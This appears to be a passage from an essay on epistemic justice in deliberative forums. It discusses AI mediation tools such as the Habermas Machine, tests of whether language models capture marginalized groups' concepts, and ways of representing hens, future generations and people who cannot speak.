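A better test would start with concepts that came from the group. *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi, 2026) treats several kinds of epistemic injustice as a gap between an ideal and what happens. For Dotson's contributory injustice, the gap is between the interpretive resources that marginalized people offer and those that others take up. The paper focuses on online platforms and illustrates its measures with a simulation, but a forum could adapt the idea to a language model.

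An organization of domestic workers might list twenty concepts that its members use to describe their work. Researchers could then do the following:

1. **Ask for definitions.** They give the model each term and have members grade its explanation. They mix in some invented terms, because a model may confidently define anything.
2. **Remove the terms.** They give the model members' stories in plain words, ask what problems the stories raise, and count how many of the concepts appear.
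3. **Ask for a summary.** They give it a discussion in which members use the terms, and count how many survive in a one-page version.

Suppose the model can explain 18 of the 20 concepts, but raises only six without prompting and keeps nine in its summary. A better prompt might help, because the model can explain most of the concepts but leaves many of them out. If it could explain only four, someone would have to supply the rest. The researchers should also give the last two tasks to human readers, since a page may be too short for 20 concepts whoever writes it.

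Not every omission from a summary is an injustice, and Liu and colleagues' definition of erasure helps to identify the ones that are. Something is erased when an output gives it less emphasis than an alternative would, the output was supposed to reflect the relevant knowledge, and the alternative would do less to repeat an existing wrong. Suppose several domestic workers at a meeting ask for a right to refuse extra hours, and a model summarizes their request as "better conditions". This counts as erasure because a summary of the same length could have included the right, and the vague version repeats the old habit of ignoring what servants ask for. If nobody had mentioned the right, omitting it from a summary of the meeting wouldn't be erasure, but omitting it from a briefing that was supposed to cover everything known about domestic work still could be.

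Researchers can test more directly whether a model can produce a group's questions by adding questions drafted by the model to the blind comparison, suggested earlier, of planners' and domestic workers' questions about care. If only the workers' draft includes a question about refusal, the comparison will have revealed an omission that no survey score would have shown.

These tests need somebody who already has the concept. To find out whether a model could help with a wrong that nobody has named, researchers could train one only on text from before 1975 and give it the women's testimony from Ithaca without the phrase "sexual harassment". They could then see whether it grouped the cases together and treated them as a problem with working conditions. Passing this test would not show that a current model has this ability, since its training data probably includes accounts of the case.

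### What a model may know that a panel doesn't

A model may still draw on more concepts from minority groups than any human panel does. A forum that fills its seats by lottery will usually include nobody from a very small group, but a model may have been trained on that group's newspapers, novels and court cases. Although Kay and colleagues are critical of AI, they say it could promote epistemic justice in several ways, including by generating new interpretive resources.

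Toole, for instance, did not learn the word "colorism" for years, although Alice Walker had already defined it in print. If Toole had described her meeting with the recruiter to a current model and asked what might explain it, the model could well have suggested the word the same day.

Some evidence also suggests that models contain more cultural knowledge than their ordinary answers show. In Daryani and colleagues' study, naming a country cut the distance by more than half, so the models already had the information. *The Culture Within* (2026) compares how models represent countries internally with World Values Survey answers from 43 countries. Countries that a model represents as similar tend to give similar answers, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.54. Geographic distance alone gives a correlation of 0.25, so the weakest of these results is barely an improvement. The comparison also doesn't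 cover groups within a country.

A language model's advantage over a panel is greatest for groups that have written a lot, and it depends on who did the writing. The work of a famous novelist like Alice Walker is likely to be in the training text, but a word that domestic workers use only among themselves in Javanese may not be. For many groups, the model will have learned mainly from educated members and from outsiders, which is another form of elite capture.

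A model that readily names people's grievances will sometimes give the wrong name, which may sound just as convincing as the right one. It would be safer to ask the model for several explanations, including innocent ones, and to ask what evidence would distinguish them.

Before it writes its agenda, a forum could ask a model for concepts used by hundreds of groups that have no seat. It would then need to pay members of those groups to correct what outsiders got wrong and add what nobody has published.

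## Using AI to mediate deliberation

Organizers can use AI before a meeting to suggest concepts for the agenda. They can also use it during the meeting to translate, manage turns, summarize, draft statements that everyone can accept, or speak for people who aren't there. Any of these could help participants notice something they would otherwise miss, but could also hide something, perhaps from more people at once than a biased chairperson could.

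### Translating

At the 2021 Global Assembly, translators short of time cut members' stories down to a sentence. Software can translate everything a speaker says and keep her original words next to each translation, so any bilingual member can check the translation. It can also give her more privacy. A member who gets her translator through a local charity may not want to criticize her family, or the charity's friends, in front of the translator.

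Translation software probably does worst in the languages with the least text online, and many people who speak only those languages are poor. A bad translation can still be fluent, so listeners would have no reason to ask what the speaker meant. A forum that uses the same software everywhere may also repeat a mistake in every group, whereas a human translator's mistake affects one group. If the software always translates a word for humiliation as "embarrassment", the whole forum will think the speakers are complaining about something minor.

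Some online forums avoid the need for translation by putting speakers of different languages in separate groups. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, a video-meeting system. In December 2022, it hosted a discussion of bullying in virtual reality among 7,863 people from 32 countries, in 19 languages. Each small group used only one language, so its members heard only from people who spoke that language.

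### Sharing out turns

More than 30,000 people used the platform between 2018 and 2025. It runs groups of 8 to 15 people without a moderator. Participants click a button to join a speaking queue that everyone can see. A turn normally lasts 45 seconds, and anyone can interrupt for 15. If someone hasn't spoken for about three minutes, the platform privately invites her to, whereas a human facilitator would usually have to single her out in front of everyone. The invitation sometimes asks about the argument in the briefing that the group has discussed least.

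The time limit prevents long speeches, but people can keep rejoining the queue. Kim's transcripts came from this platform, and the men in those groups still talked more than the women. The developers also considered a weighted queue, which was slightly more equitable, but early tests favoured a simple queue whose order people could see. A forum might get both advantages by publishing its weighting rule, such as that whoever has spoken least goes next.

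The private invitations can bring up a neglected argument only if it is on the organizers' approved list. The platform could remind a group that it hadn't discussed the cost of care, but it couldn't bring up the right to refuse because that wasn't on the list.

The platform also scores speech for toxicity and refers suspect remarks to a human supervisor. Carstens and Friess (2024) warn in *AI Within Online Discussions* that tools that look for uncivil language and formal arguments risk excluding minority voices and favour more educated people. A worker who repeats her employer's insult could trigger such a filter, so it matters that a person makes the final decision.

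Gelauff and colleagues cite a Finnish trial that randomly assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, online with a human moderator, or on the platform without one. Opinions shifted similarly in all three groups. Automated moderation therefore doesn't seem to change the overall result much, but the similar shifts don't show whether it got the same people to speak.

Participants in the 32-country forum spent an average of about 2.4 of the 5 scheduled hours in their groups. If the people who left early had worse internet connections or children to look after, equal speaking times among those who stayed would give a false impression of fairness.

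### Summarizing

Each group on the platform can send two questions to a panel of experts. Within minutes, a program sorts the questions from all the groups into clusters and produces a small representative set. A similar program, run on every unemployment claim like Carmita Wood's, might have shown that women in different towns were describing the same thing in different words.

But a program that looks for clusters will tend to drop a point that only one person made. On the platform, such a point may never reach the program, because group members first rank one another's questions, and the other nine are unlikely to rank a question highly if they don't understand it.

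Forum organizers could ask for two summaries, one of what many people said and one of what only one or two people said, with links to the speakers' own words. The second would contain a lot of irrelevant material, but someone looking for missing knowledge should start there.

### The Habermas Machine

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind named after Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, mostly in groups of about five. The members of a group never talk to one another. Each question takes about 15 minutes:

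1. **Private opinions.** Each person spends five minutes writing a short paragraph that gives an opinion and usually the reasons for it.
2. **Candidate statements.** A language model uses these paragraphs to write many possible statements for the group.
3. **Predicted rankings.** A second model predicts how each person would rank the candidates, based on what that person wrote.
4. **Aggregation.** The machine combines the predicted rankings as if they were ballots in a ranked-choice election, using a rule that stops near-identical candidates from splitting the vote. The group sees the leading candidates and ranks them, and the same rule picks the winner.
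5. **Critiques.** Each person privately writes what is wrong with the winning statement.
6. **Revision.** The machine uses the critiques to produce new candidates, and the group ranks these too. Everyone then chooses between the first winner and the revised one.

To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers set up 75 groups of six and randomly picked one member of each to write statements. These mediators received some training and could earn a bonus if the group preferred their statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. But the mediators were amateurs and had no critique round, so the experiment doesn't show how the full procedure compares with a skilled professional who can also revise.

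A separate group of 155 judges rated the machine's statements clearer and more informative. Their ratings showed no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarized the opinions or whether they included the minority's view, which matters more for finding overlooked knowledge.

Critiques improved the statements. Participants preferred the revised version 64% to 68% of the time. They also ranked revisions that used their critiques above ones that the machine had written without seeing them, so their preference wasn't just due to the extra work they had put in.

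Tessler and colleagues measured the minority's influence by using software to place each opinion and statement on a line between agreeing and disagreeing with a proposal. The minority made up 29% of a group on average. Its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, equal to its share, and 0.36 in the revised ones. This is good evidence against the suspicion that the machine's statements simply reflect the majority's views.

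The measure has a serious gap, though. It records which side people take but not their reasons, so it doesn't count someone as a minority if she agrees with everyone else for a reason nobody else has.

### A statement that everyone accepts

Suppose five people discuss whether households should pay domestic workers more in exchange for flexible hours. One of them, a domestic worker, is bothered by never knowing whether she will have an evening free, but she has trouble putting this into words. She writes, "More money would be good. But you're never really finished."

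The machine produces three candidates:

- **A:** Workers should get higher pay for flexible hours, with respect on both sides.
- **B:** Workers should get higher pay and a day's notice of any change.
- **C:** Workers should get higher pay and be free to refuse any evening.

The table shows the rankings the machine predicts from what the five people wrote, and the rankings those people would have given if the worker could have explained herself to the others.

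| Member | Predicted ranking | Ranking after an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| Disabled man who employs a helper | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| Retired teacher | B, A, C | C, B, A |
| Student | A, C, B | C, A, B |
| Domestic worker | B, A, C | C, B, A |

In the predicted rankings, A beats B by three votes to two and C by five to none. Everyone can accept A, including the worker, who does want higher pay and respect. The machine's prediction of her ranking is wrong, since she would rank C first if she saw it, but correcting it wouldn't change the result because A would still beat C by four votes to one.

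The loss occurs because the others did not learn what it is like never to have a free evening. If the worker had explained this, the teacher and the student would have changed their minds, and C would have beaten both A and B by three to two.

The critique round gives her a second chance, but she still lacks the words she needs. If she writes that "respect" doesn't quite cover it, the revised statement may say "genuine respect". The measure of minority influence wouldn't detect the problem, because all five people favour higher pay. A rule that protected the least satisfied member wouldn't help either, because nobody strongly dislikes A.

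If the five had met in person, the teacher might have asked her what she meant by "never really finished". But she might have said nothing with an employer in the room, so being able to answer the machine privately has some value. The machine could also have helped by showing her C, in which she might have recognized her own complaint. A forum could show each member a few candidates that the machine predicts will lose, and ask whether any of them expresses something the member had been trying to say.

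### Critics and replies

*Towards Automating Deliberation?* (Palomo Hernández, 2025) argues that the machine's design overvalues agreement, confines participation to a private space, and reduces people to producing and rating opinions. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's related objection that Habermas himself didn't argue for organizing deliberation around the goal of consensus. In *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM), Henrik Skaug Sætra adds that the experiments didn't measure whether participants came to respect or understand one another. He thinks disagreements and emotional reactions help people see what others value, which the domestic worker's group failed to do.

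Tessler and colleagues had anticipated some of this, writing that a group statement can reflect a range of opinions and that people may endorse it because they consider the process fair. In *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), Tessler and several other designers of the machine add that a mediator could state what the group agrees on and what it still disputes, and that people should treat its output as a proposal, not a binding policy. They concede that private mediation may lose the trust and empathy that people build face to face. But a decision usually affects many more people than can meet in person, which they see as a reason to favour a method that can include more of them.

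These replies answer the objection about agreement only if designers change the system's objective. The tested version picks the statements it predicts people will endorse, and people may not endorse an accurate list of disagreements.

The designers also suggest that a mediator could ask clarifying questions when its prediction of what someone wants is uncertain, and show people its predictions so they can correct them. A question such as "What would being finished look like?" might have helped the domestic worker more than anything else in the procedure. But the mediator would ask it only if its prediction were uncertain, and it could easily classify her remark as an ordinary complaint about long hours. The designers acknowledge a similar risk for people who write in nonstandard English, whose preferences language models may predict less accurately.

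Unusual points can also get lost in larger groups. For 1,000 people, the designers propose having the machine find common ground at 100 tables of ten, then among ten tables at a time, and finally among the ten resulting clusters. Participants could inspect the statements at every level, which is an advantage over a single summary. But an unusual point would have to be kept in all three rounds. If it has a 60% chance of being kept in each, it has only about a 22% chance of reaching the final statement.

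Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg ask why participants liked the statements. According to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, a summary of their letter to the journal, they worry that the machine seemed objective to people who misunderstood design choices such as how it ranks statements. Participants knew that an algorithm had written the group statements. Researchers could test this worry by giving everyone the same statements, but telling half the people that a person wrote them and the other half that a machine did.

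The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* objects that deliberative uses of AI tend to ignore the organized factions that compete for power in politics. An employers' association could, for example, tell its members what to write. The designers admit that people might misstate their opinions to influence the result, and say they don't know how well the machine would work if they did.

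Other people may refuse to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a review, describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, write of an "AI penalty" and a "new deliberative divide". If marginalized people have more reason to distrust such systems, they could decide not to join, and an audit of the transcript wouldn't reveal their absence.

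As of October 2026, no independent team seems to have repeated the Habermas Machine experiments. The closest thing to a field test is still the "virtual citizens' assembly" that the machine's designers ran in 2023. A representative sample of 200 people used the machine for an hour a week over three weeks and heard no expert testimony.

### Mediators that persuade

On some questions, people in the virtual assembly tended to move in the same direction whichever group they were in. The share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and the share who wanted to make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Either good arguments or a biased mediator could produce such shifts.

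Tessler and colleagues found no significant relationship between how many of the machine's statements favoured a proposal and how far groups moved towards it. The estimate was positive, however, and the data are compatible with anything from no effect to one more than twice the estimate. Comparing groups also can't detect a lean that is the same in all of them, and the assembly had no groups that deliberated without the machine.

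Hackenburg and colleagues, in the June 2026 preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems out-persuaded champion debaters and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. An AI mediator's job is to express what the group thinks rather than to persuade, but people may be less wary of a statement written in their own group's name than of a canvasser. In two-thirds of the rounds in the Habermas Machine experiments, participants said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original paragraph did.

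Language models have skewed values. If the same model mediates every group, the groups may agree because of the model's skew, and each further group that agrees might add almost nothing to the evidence from the first. A forum could assign different models to different groups and check whether the conclusions vary with the model, but this would not reveal a skew that all the models share.

### Speaking for absent people

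In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) tested a tool for adding missing perspectives to a discussion. They used it at a three-day assembly where 19 undergraduates discussed how to make their campus more sustainable. The students had volunteered and already cared about the environment, so many perspectives were missing.

The students first talked in groups of four or five for half an hour while the tool transcribed the discussion. A language model then invented three people whom the decisions might affect, such as a small business owner or a member of the university's maintenance staff, and gave each a biography. The students picked one of these personas and read that person's possible objections, points the discussion had left out, and sometimes a question for the expert panel.

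The students gave the tool an average of 6.2 for starting discussion of missing perspectives and 5.6 for usefulness, apparently on a seven-point scale. One liked getting "blind spots on demand". Another said a business owner seemed to represent "people like my mom". At least two groups recommended questions about small businesses that closely resembled the personas' questions.

The questions themselves scored lower, at 5.4, and the students didn't use most of them. Some found them too general or had already thought of them. The designers may be partly responsible, since they instructed the model to keep its questions "relatively general". One student had the deeper worry that the tool might become "a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices".

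The study can't show whether that worry is justified. It had no comparison group, and Fulay and Roy didn't ask any business owners or maintenance staff whether the personas resembled them. The students reported more empathy for people who disagreed with them, but they had taken part in other discussions before using the tool.

A better use of personas is to help a forum discover whom it forgot to include. A student remarked of one persona that someone who worked in facilities would know more about where waste occurs than the university's president would. Real maintenance staff presumably worked nearby, so the obvious next step was to invite one. Once a forum knows who is missing, those people can usually speak for themselves, and they can raise points that a model's simplified portrayal of their group would leave out.

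*Habermolt* (2026) goes further than personas and proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. Even with an AI mediator, participants have to read, write and keep returning to the discussion, which takes time many of them don't have. A domestic worker with no free evenings might be able to take part only through a representative. But it could draw only on what she had told it, which in the example above was "you're never really finished".

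### When each job helps

| Job | Conditions under which it is likely to help | Comparison that nobody seems to have made |
|---|---|---|
| Translating | Listeners can check the original words, and a human translator is available for languages that software handles badly | Software and human translators work on the same personal stories, and the speakers judge what each left out |
| Sharing out turns | The rule is public, and prompts invite new points as well as listed ones | Groups with and without private prompts, scored by how often marginalized members' points get an answer |
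| Summarizing | Readers can trace every line to a speaker, and rare points have their own list | How many points made by only one person survive in summaries by models and by people |
| Drafting common statements | Members discuss the draft together and can attach a dissent | The machine's full procedure against professional mediators who also receive critiques |
| Speaking for absent people | The forum uses the result to decide whom to invite, or can't reach the people in time | AI personas, role-play by members, and real people from the same group |

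Drafting most needs a direct test, because nobody has a reason to look for what a successful common statement left out. Researchers could tell one member of each group about a relevant experience, without supplying an argument based on it, and count how often the final statement reflects it. Some groups would use an AI mediator, some a professional mediator, and the rest would talk and write a statement together without a mediator. If the experience influenced 40% of statements under one method and 60% under another, about 100 groups per method would give a good chance of detecting the difference. Tessler and colleagues' main experiments used 349 groups.

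## Representing beings who cannot testify

A forum can show an AI persona of a maintenance worker to real maintenance workers and ask whether it sounds like them. It can't check a persona of a hen, or of someone who will be born in 2300, in this way. Standpoint theory also has trouble with such beings, because it relies on people who can compare their experiences and tell others what they have worked out.

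### Why they can't testify

Animal advocates often call themselves a "voice for the voiceless", a phrase that became common after Ella Wheeler Wilcox used it in a 1910 poem. Sunaura Taylor criticizes the phrase as ableist in *On Ableism and Animals*, an excerpt from her 2017 book *Beasts of Burden* published in The New Inquiry. The phrase also groups together beings who are silent for different reasons.

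Hens share no language with people, but people can watch their behavior, and few doubt that hens feel pain. Some people with profound cognitive disabilities don't speak either, but relatives who have known them for years can often tell what they want. Future people will have languages, but nobody can observe them yet. The forum's decisions may also affect which people are born, a difficulty that the philosopher Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem.

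Possible digital minds are the reverse case. A language model can write "I am suffering", but it learned to write from people who suffered, so it might produce that sentence whether or not it felt anything. The philosopher Jonathan Birch calls this the gaming problem in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024). People disagree about how to interpret the model's behaviour and about whether there is anyone to represent.

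Not much of standpoint theory applies directly to these beings. As far as anyone knows, hens don't work anything out together, so under the achievement thesis they can't have a standpoint. Harding's advice about questions is easier to apply, because a person can start her questions from a life she doesn't live, but a hen can't tell a planner that he has started from the wrong place.

### Alcoff's tests for speaking for others

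In *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, Alcoff (1991) asks whether it is ever legitimate to speak for people who are unlike oneself or less privileged. One of her examples is Anne Cameron, a white Canadian author who wrote about the lives of Native women in the first person, as if she were Native. At a book fair in Montreal in 1988, a group of Native Canadian writers asked her to "move over" because her books disempowered Native authors, and she agreed. In another example, President George H. W. Bush declared that the people of Panama wanted their ruler, Manuel Noriega, out of power, and then planned an invasion.

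Alcoff doesn't conclude that people should speak only for themselves, since keeping quiet can be a way to avoid responsibility. She proposes four things for a speaker to do:

1. Examine the urge to speak, and often resist it.
2. Consider how her own position affects what she says and how others hear it.
3. Hold herself accountable for what she says.
4. Look at what her words do once she has said them.

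A proxy for hens can do the first two with help from critics, who can point out that an egg producer or an animal charity pays her salary. The third, accountability, is harder. Cameron was accountable to people who could tell her to stop, while a hen's proxy can be accountable only to other humans, such as a court or a rival proxy. Moving over wouldn't help either, because hens can't speak for themselves.

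How well a proxy can check the effects of her advocacy depends on whom she represents. Someone who argues for a new kind of barn can visit it in a year and see how the hens are, but someone who speaks for people in 2300 will be dead before anyone can check. For a digital mind, it isn't clear what a good effect would look like, since developers could train the system to report contentment.

### Can people listen to animals?

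The feminist scholar Josephine Donovan thinks animals do tell people what they want. In *Animal Rights and Feminist Theory* (1990), she argued that people shouldn't kill or eat animals because animals don't want to be killed or eaten, and people know it. She objects that Tom Regan's animal rights theory and Peter Singer's utilitarianism favour reason or calculation and obscure the particular circumstances of each case. She recommends a dialogue in which people pay attention to individual animals and care about what they communicate. She has also drawn on Lukács, who thought workers could see through capitalism because it treated them as commodities even though they were subjects. Farmed animals are also both commodities and subjects, but humans have to put the animals' standpoint into words.

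According to The Veterinarian's *Feminism and the ethic of caring*, Donovan would grant moral status to creatures "with whom one can communicate cognitively and emotionally as to their needs and wishes". This makes an animal's status depend partly on how well people can understand it. An octopus would have a weak claim to status, and someone who hasn't been born would have none. Donovan also considers Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could talk, we could not understand him. That seems too pessimistic about pain and fear, which hens show in ways people can learn to recognize, but it is more persuasive about how a hen experiences living among 10,000 others.

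The political philosophers Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka argue in *Zoopolis* (2011) that domesticated animals should count as citizens. They borrow the idea of "dependent agency" from work on disability, where it means that someone can express and pursue her own good with the help of people who know her well. Eva Meijer goes further and argues in *When Animals Speak* (2019) that animals already communicate politically, for instance when they resist people or keep returning to a contested place. On her view, people can deliberate with animals over time by changing something in a shared environment and watching how the animals respond.

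An interviewee in *Listen to Us*, a study of how people perceive animals' voices, worries that "speaking for animals" implies that they can't communicate. But someone still has to tell the people conducting a moral inquiry what the animals communicated. *Speaking With, Not For*, a paper on animal advocacy and sanctuaries, acknowledges that animals' experiences always reach the public through human representations. If a farmer sees contentment in a flock and an activist watching the same flock sees despair, telling them both to listen harder won't settle their disagreement.

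### What carers know

The philosopher Eva Kittay has a daughter, Sesha, who has profound cognitive disabilities and doesn't speak. Kittay says Sesha is affectionate and loves music. Kittay objects to philosophers who compare people like Sesha with animals to make a point about moral status, often without having spent time with anyone like her. She asks them to know the subjects they use in their arguments and to admit what they don't know.

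Carers can learn things that a visiting expert would miss, for example that a certain sound means pain, or that a woman who turns her head away is tired rather than refusing food. This knowledge is partly a skill, and they may be unable to explain it. Many carers are poorly paid women or mothers whom professionals dismiss as too emotional, so they can suffer testimonial injustice themselves.

People who speak for those who cannot testify can be badly wrong. In "facilitated communication", a helper supports the hand or arm of a disabled person as he types. In the early 1990s, many parents and professionals believed that people who had never spoken were writing fluent sentences this way. Researchers tested this by showing the disabled person one picture and the helper another. The typed word named what the helper had seen. The helpers were mostly sincere and didn't know that they were writing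 the messages themselves.

The test worked because it gave the helper and the disabled person different information. A forum could check other carers' interpretations in a similar way. It could film Sesha listening to different pieces of music, remove the sound, and ask two people who know her well to say separately which pieces she enjoyed. If they agree, they are probably responding to something she does; otherwise, at least one of them is mistaken.

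### Role-playing the future

The economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo proposed that some living people should negotiate on behalf of future generations, and he called this group a "Ministry of the Future". In *Future Design* (2019), he recalls his surprise at being told that the Iroquois already made decisions from the perspective of the seventh generation to come.

*Negotiating with the future* (Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues, 2016) tested the idea on 180 students at a Japanese university. Groups of three had up to ten minutes to choose between two sums of money, and then divided the sum they chose among themselves. The groups were arranged in chains of five, and each could see what the earlier groups in its chain had done. The first group could take 3,600 yen (option A) or 2,700 yen (option B). Whenever a group took A, both amounts fell by 900 yen for the next group, whereas B left them unchanged.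 In seven of the twelve chains, one member of each group was instructed to negotiate on behalf of the groups that followed, but still got a share of their own group's money.

Later experiments used the same kind of game elsewhere. The table shows how often people chose the sustainable option, B.

| Where, and what the researchers added | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese students: one member speaks for later groups | 28% (7 of 25) | 60% (21 of 35) |
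| Dhaka, Bangladesh: one member speaks for later groups | About 30% | About 30% |
| Bangladeshi villages: one member speaks for later groups | 74% (31 of 42) | 86% (36 of 42) |
| Bangladesh: everyone first role-plays the next group | About 30% | Over 80% |
| Nepal: groups leave their reasons for later groups | 64% | 85% |

The Japanese result is less certain than it looks. Kamijo and colleagues compared 60 groups as though they were independent, but groups in the same chain affected one another. If one compares the twelve chains instead, a difference this large would arise by chance about 5% of the time, rather than the 2% in their test. Kamijo and colleagues also acknowledge that Japanese students may have done what they thought their professors wanted.

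The proxies seem to have influenced the other members of their groups, 54% of whom ended up favouring B, compared with 28% of members in groups without a proxy. The researchers also used the questionnaires to classify students by whether they tended to care about other people's payoffs. Among groups with at least one member who didn't, none of the nine without a proxy chose B, but 13 of the 21 with a proxy did. Yet ten of the 33 proxies whose final opinions the researchers could identify favoured A, the option that hurt the people they were supposed to represent. A forum that appoints proxies should probably not let them share in the gains.

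Shahrier, Kotani and Saijo (2016), in *Intergenerational sustainability and the degree of capitalism in the society*, ran the Bangladeshi experiments with a single proxy. They found no difference in Dhaka, and the difference in the villages was small enough to be due to chance. A method that influences students in Japan may therefore have no effect elsewhere.

*Intergenerational sustainability dilemma and a potential resolution* (Shahrier, Kotani and Saijo, 2023) describes a stronger version. All three members first pretend to be the next group and say what they want the present group to choose. They then choose again as themselves. If the two choices differ, a majority vote decides between them (Saijo, 2025, *Future design*). This version may work better because it prevents members from leaving the future to a colleague, which is what Táíwò objected to in deference.

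In 2015 the town of Yahaba asked some residents to plan for 2060 from the present, and others to imagine that they had travelled to 2060 without ageing. The second group wore festival coats to get into the part. Saijo reports that they were much more creative than the first group, and that residents later proposed an increase in water rates, which the town adopted. But he invented the method, and the exercise wasn't a controlled experiment. He also notes that separate present and future groups can reach a deadlock.

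A more important limitation here is that the players in all the games knew exactly what the next group would want, which was more money. The proxies needed a reason to care about later groups, but had nothing to learn about them. In a long reflection, future people's values might be the main thing in dispute. One of the Yahaba time travellers' proposals was a nature park dedicated to Kenji Miyazawa, a Japanese author who had climbed a local mountain. The idea comes from people who love Miyazawa now, and the residents of 2060 may never have read him.

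Role-taking can therefore make people give more weight to interests they already know about, such as having clean water, but it can't reveal a moral concept that people will develop in 200 years. To allow for such concepts, the present generation can only leave its successors the means to change course and a record of its reasons. The Nepalese result suggests that knowing others will read those reasons may also improve the decision.

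### Choosing housing for hens

Suppose a forum has to choose how to house laying hens. One option is a large cage with perches and a nest box. The other is a barn with several tiers, where hens can move freely but more of them break their breastbones in falls and collisions. The forum could use five methods to represent the hens.

| Method | What it brings | How to find its errors |
|---|---|---|
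| Appointed guardian | Someone who can demand answers and delay a decision | Appoint two guardians separately, and compare what each leaves out |
| Carers as witnesses | Signs of fear or illness that farm workers notice daily | Have workers rate flocks, then have vets examine the birds without seeing the ratings |
| Preference tests | What hens choose, and how hard they will work for it | Repeat the tests with hens from other housing, and over a longer time |
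| Citizens' panel | A judgment about what people should give up for the hens' sake | Give the same case to a second panel with a different briefing |
| Role-taking | Questions nobody has asked from the hens' side | Write down what the "hens" want before looking at the preference tests |

Researchers have used preference tests to correct human guesses about hens. In 1965 a British government committee recommended against fine hexagonal wire for cage floors, apparently because it looked uncomfortable. When researchers let hens choose in 1973, the hens preferred the fine wire to a heavier mesh, perhaps because it supported their feet at more points. Someone role-playing a hen would probably have made the same mistake as the committee.

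The tests can mislead too. In the 1970s the zoologist Marian Dawkins let hens choose between a cage and an outdoor run. Hens that had lived in cages chose the cage at first, but came to prefer the run once they had experienced it. This problem of adaptive preferences is easier to solve for hens than for the widows near Calcutta, because a researcher can give hens a few days outside and repeat the test. Researchers can also measure how much a hen wants something. In experiments, hens about to lay worked at least as hard to reach a nest box as they did to reach food after four hours without it.

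But a hen can't choose between room to walk today and a broken bone next month, because she can't know the two are connected. She also can't say how much higher the price of eggs should be. Birch would give questions like these to a panel of ordinary citizens. Experts would first tell the panel what the evidence shows and where they disagree. The panel would then judge which precautions are proportionate, asking whether each is permissible in principle, adequate to the risk, no more burdensome than necessary, and consistent with the panel's other commitments.

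Birch's division of labour keeps scientists from passing off their values as findings. But the panel's members are all human and most eat eggs, so averaging their opinions won't remove a bias in favour of cheap eggs. The consistency test helps a little. If the panel accepts crowding for hens that it would reject for dogs, it should have to name a difference between the two that justifies this. A second panel might catch a slanted briefing, but it would probably share the first panel's bias.

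A farm worker could be both the most useful witness and the most vulnerable. She may know that hens pile up and smother one another in a certain corner of the barn, but she may lose her job if she says so. The forum should take her testimony privately and then put a camera in that corner.

### Is standpoint theory needed for this?

A sceptic could say that none of this needs standpoint theory, because preference tests and veterinary records are ordinary evidence and what people owe hens is a matter for moral argument. The history of hen welfare partly supports this view. Public concern over *Animal Machines*, a 1964 book about factory farming by the British campaigner Ruth Harrison, led the government to set up its committee. Neither Harrison nor the scientists who later corrected the committee about floors needed a theory of the hen's standpoint.

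One reply is that the forum's question, how to house laying hens, assumes that there should be such hens. Someone who started from a hen's life might ask why she lays about 300 eggs a year when her wild ancestors laid far fewer, and whether this helps explain why her bones break. They might also ask what happened to her brothers, since hatcheries usually kill male chicks on the day they hatch. The two housing systems don't differ on either point, so a forum that only compared them would have no reason to raise either.

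As the sceptic can point out, any thoughtful person could ask these questions, just as they could ask the domestic worker's. But standpoint theory gives a forum a rule requiring somebody to ask them.

Standpoint theory applies more directly to the carers. Farm workers and the mothers of disabled children can meet, compare what they have noticed and work out why others don't believe them. They can achieve a standpoint in the full sense, though it would be their own and not that of the beings they care for. Their interests can also conflict with those beings' interests, for instance if a barn that is better for hens makes the workers breathe in more dust.

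The sceptic therefore seems right that standpoint theory gives a proxy no special authority. A hen has experiences that nobody else has, but premise (1) is about moral knowledge, and there is no sign that hens have any. A forum can still lack evidence about hens' lives and a reason to take that evidence seriously.

Replacing one forum with several would help hens less than it helps domestic workers, because hens can't hold their own forum and would need human proxies in every one. It could still help if the forums came from traditions that treat animals differently. Jains, who try to avoid harming any living thing, have long run shelters for sick and unwanted animals, but they would probably get no seats in a single worldwide lottery for 100.
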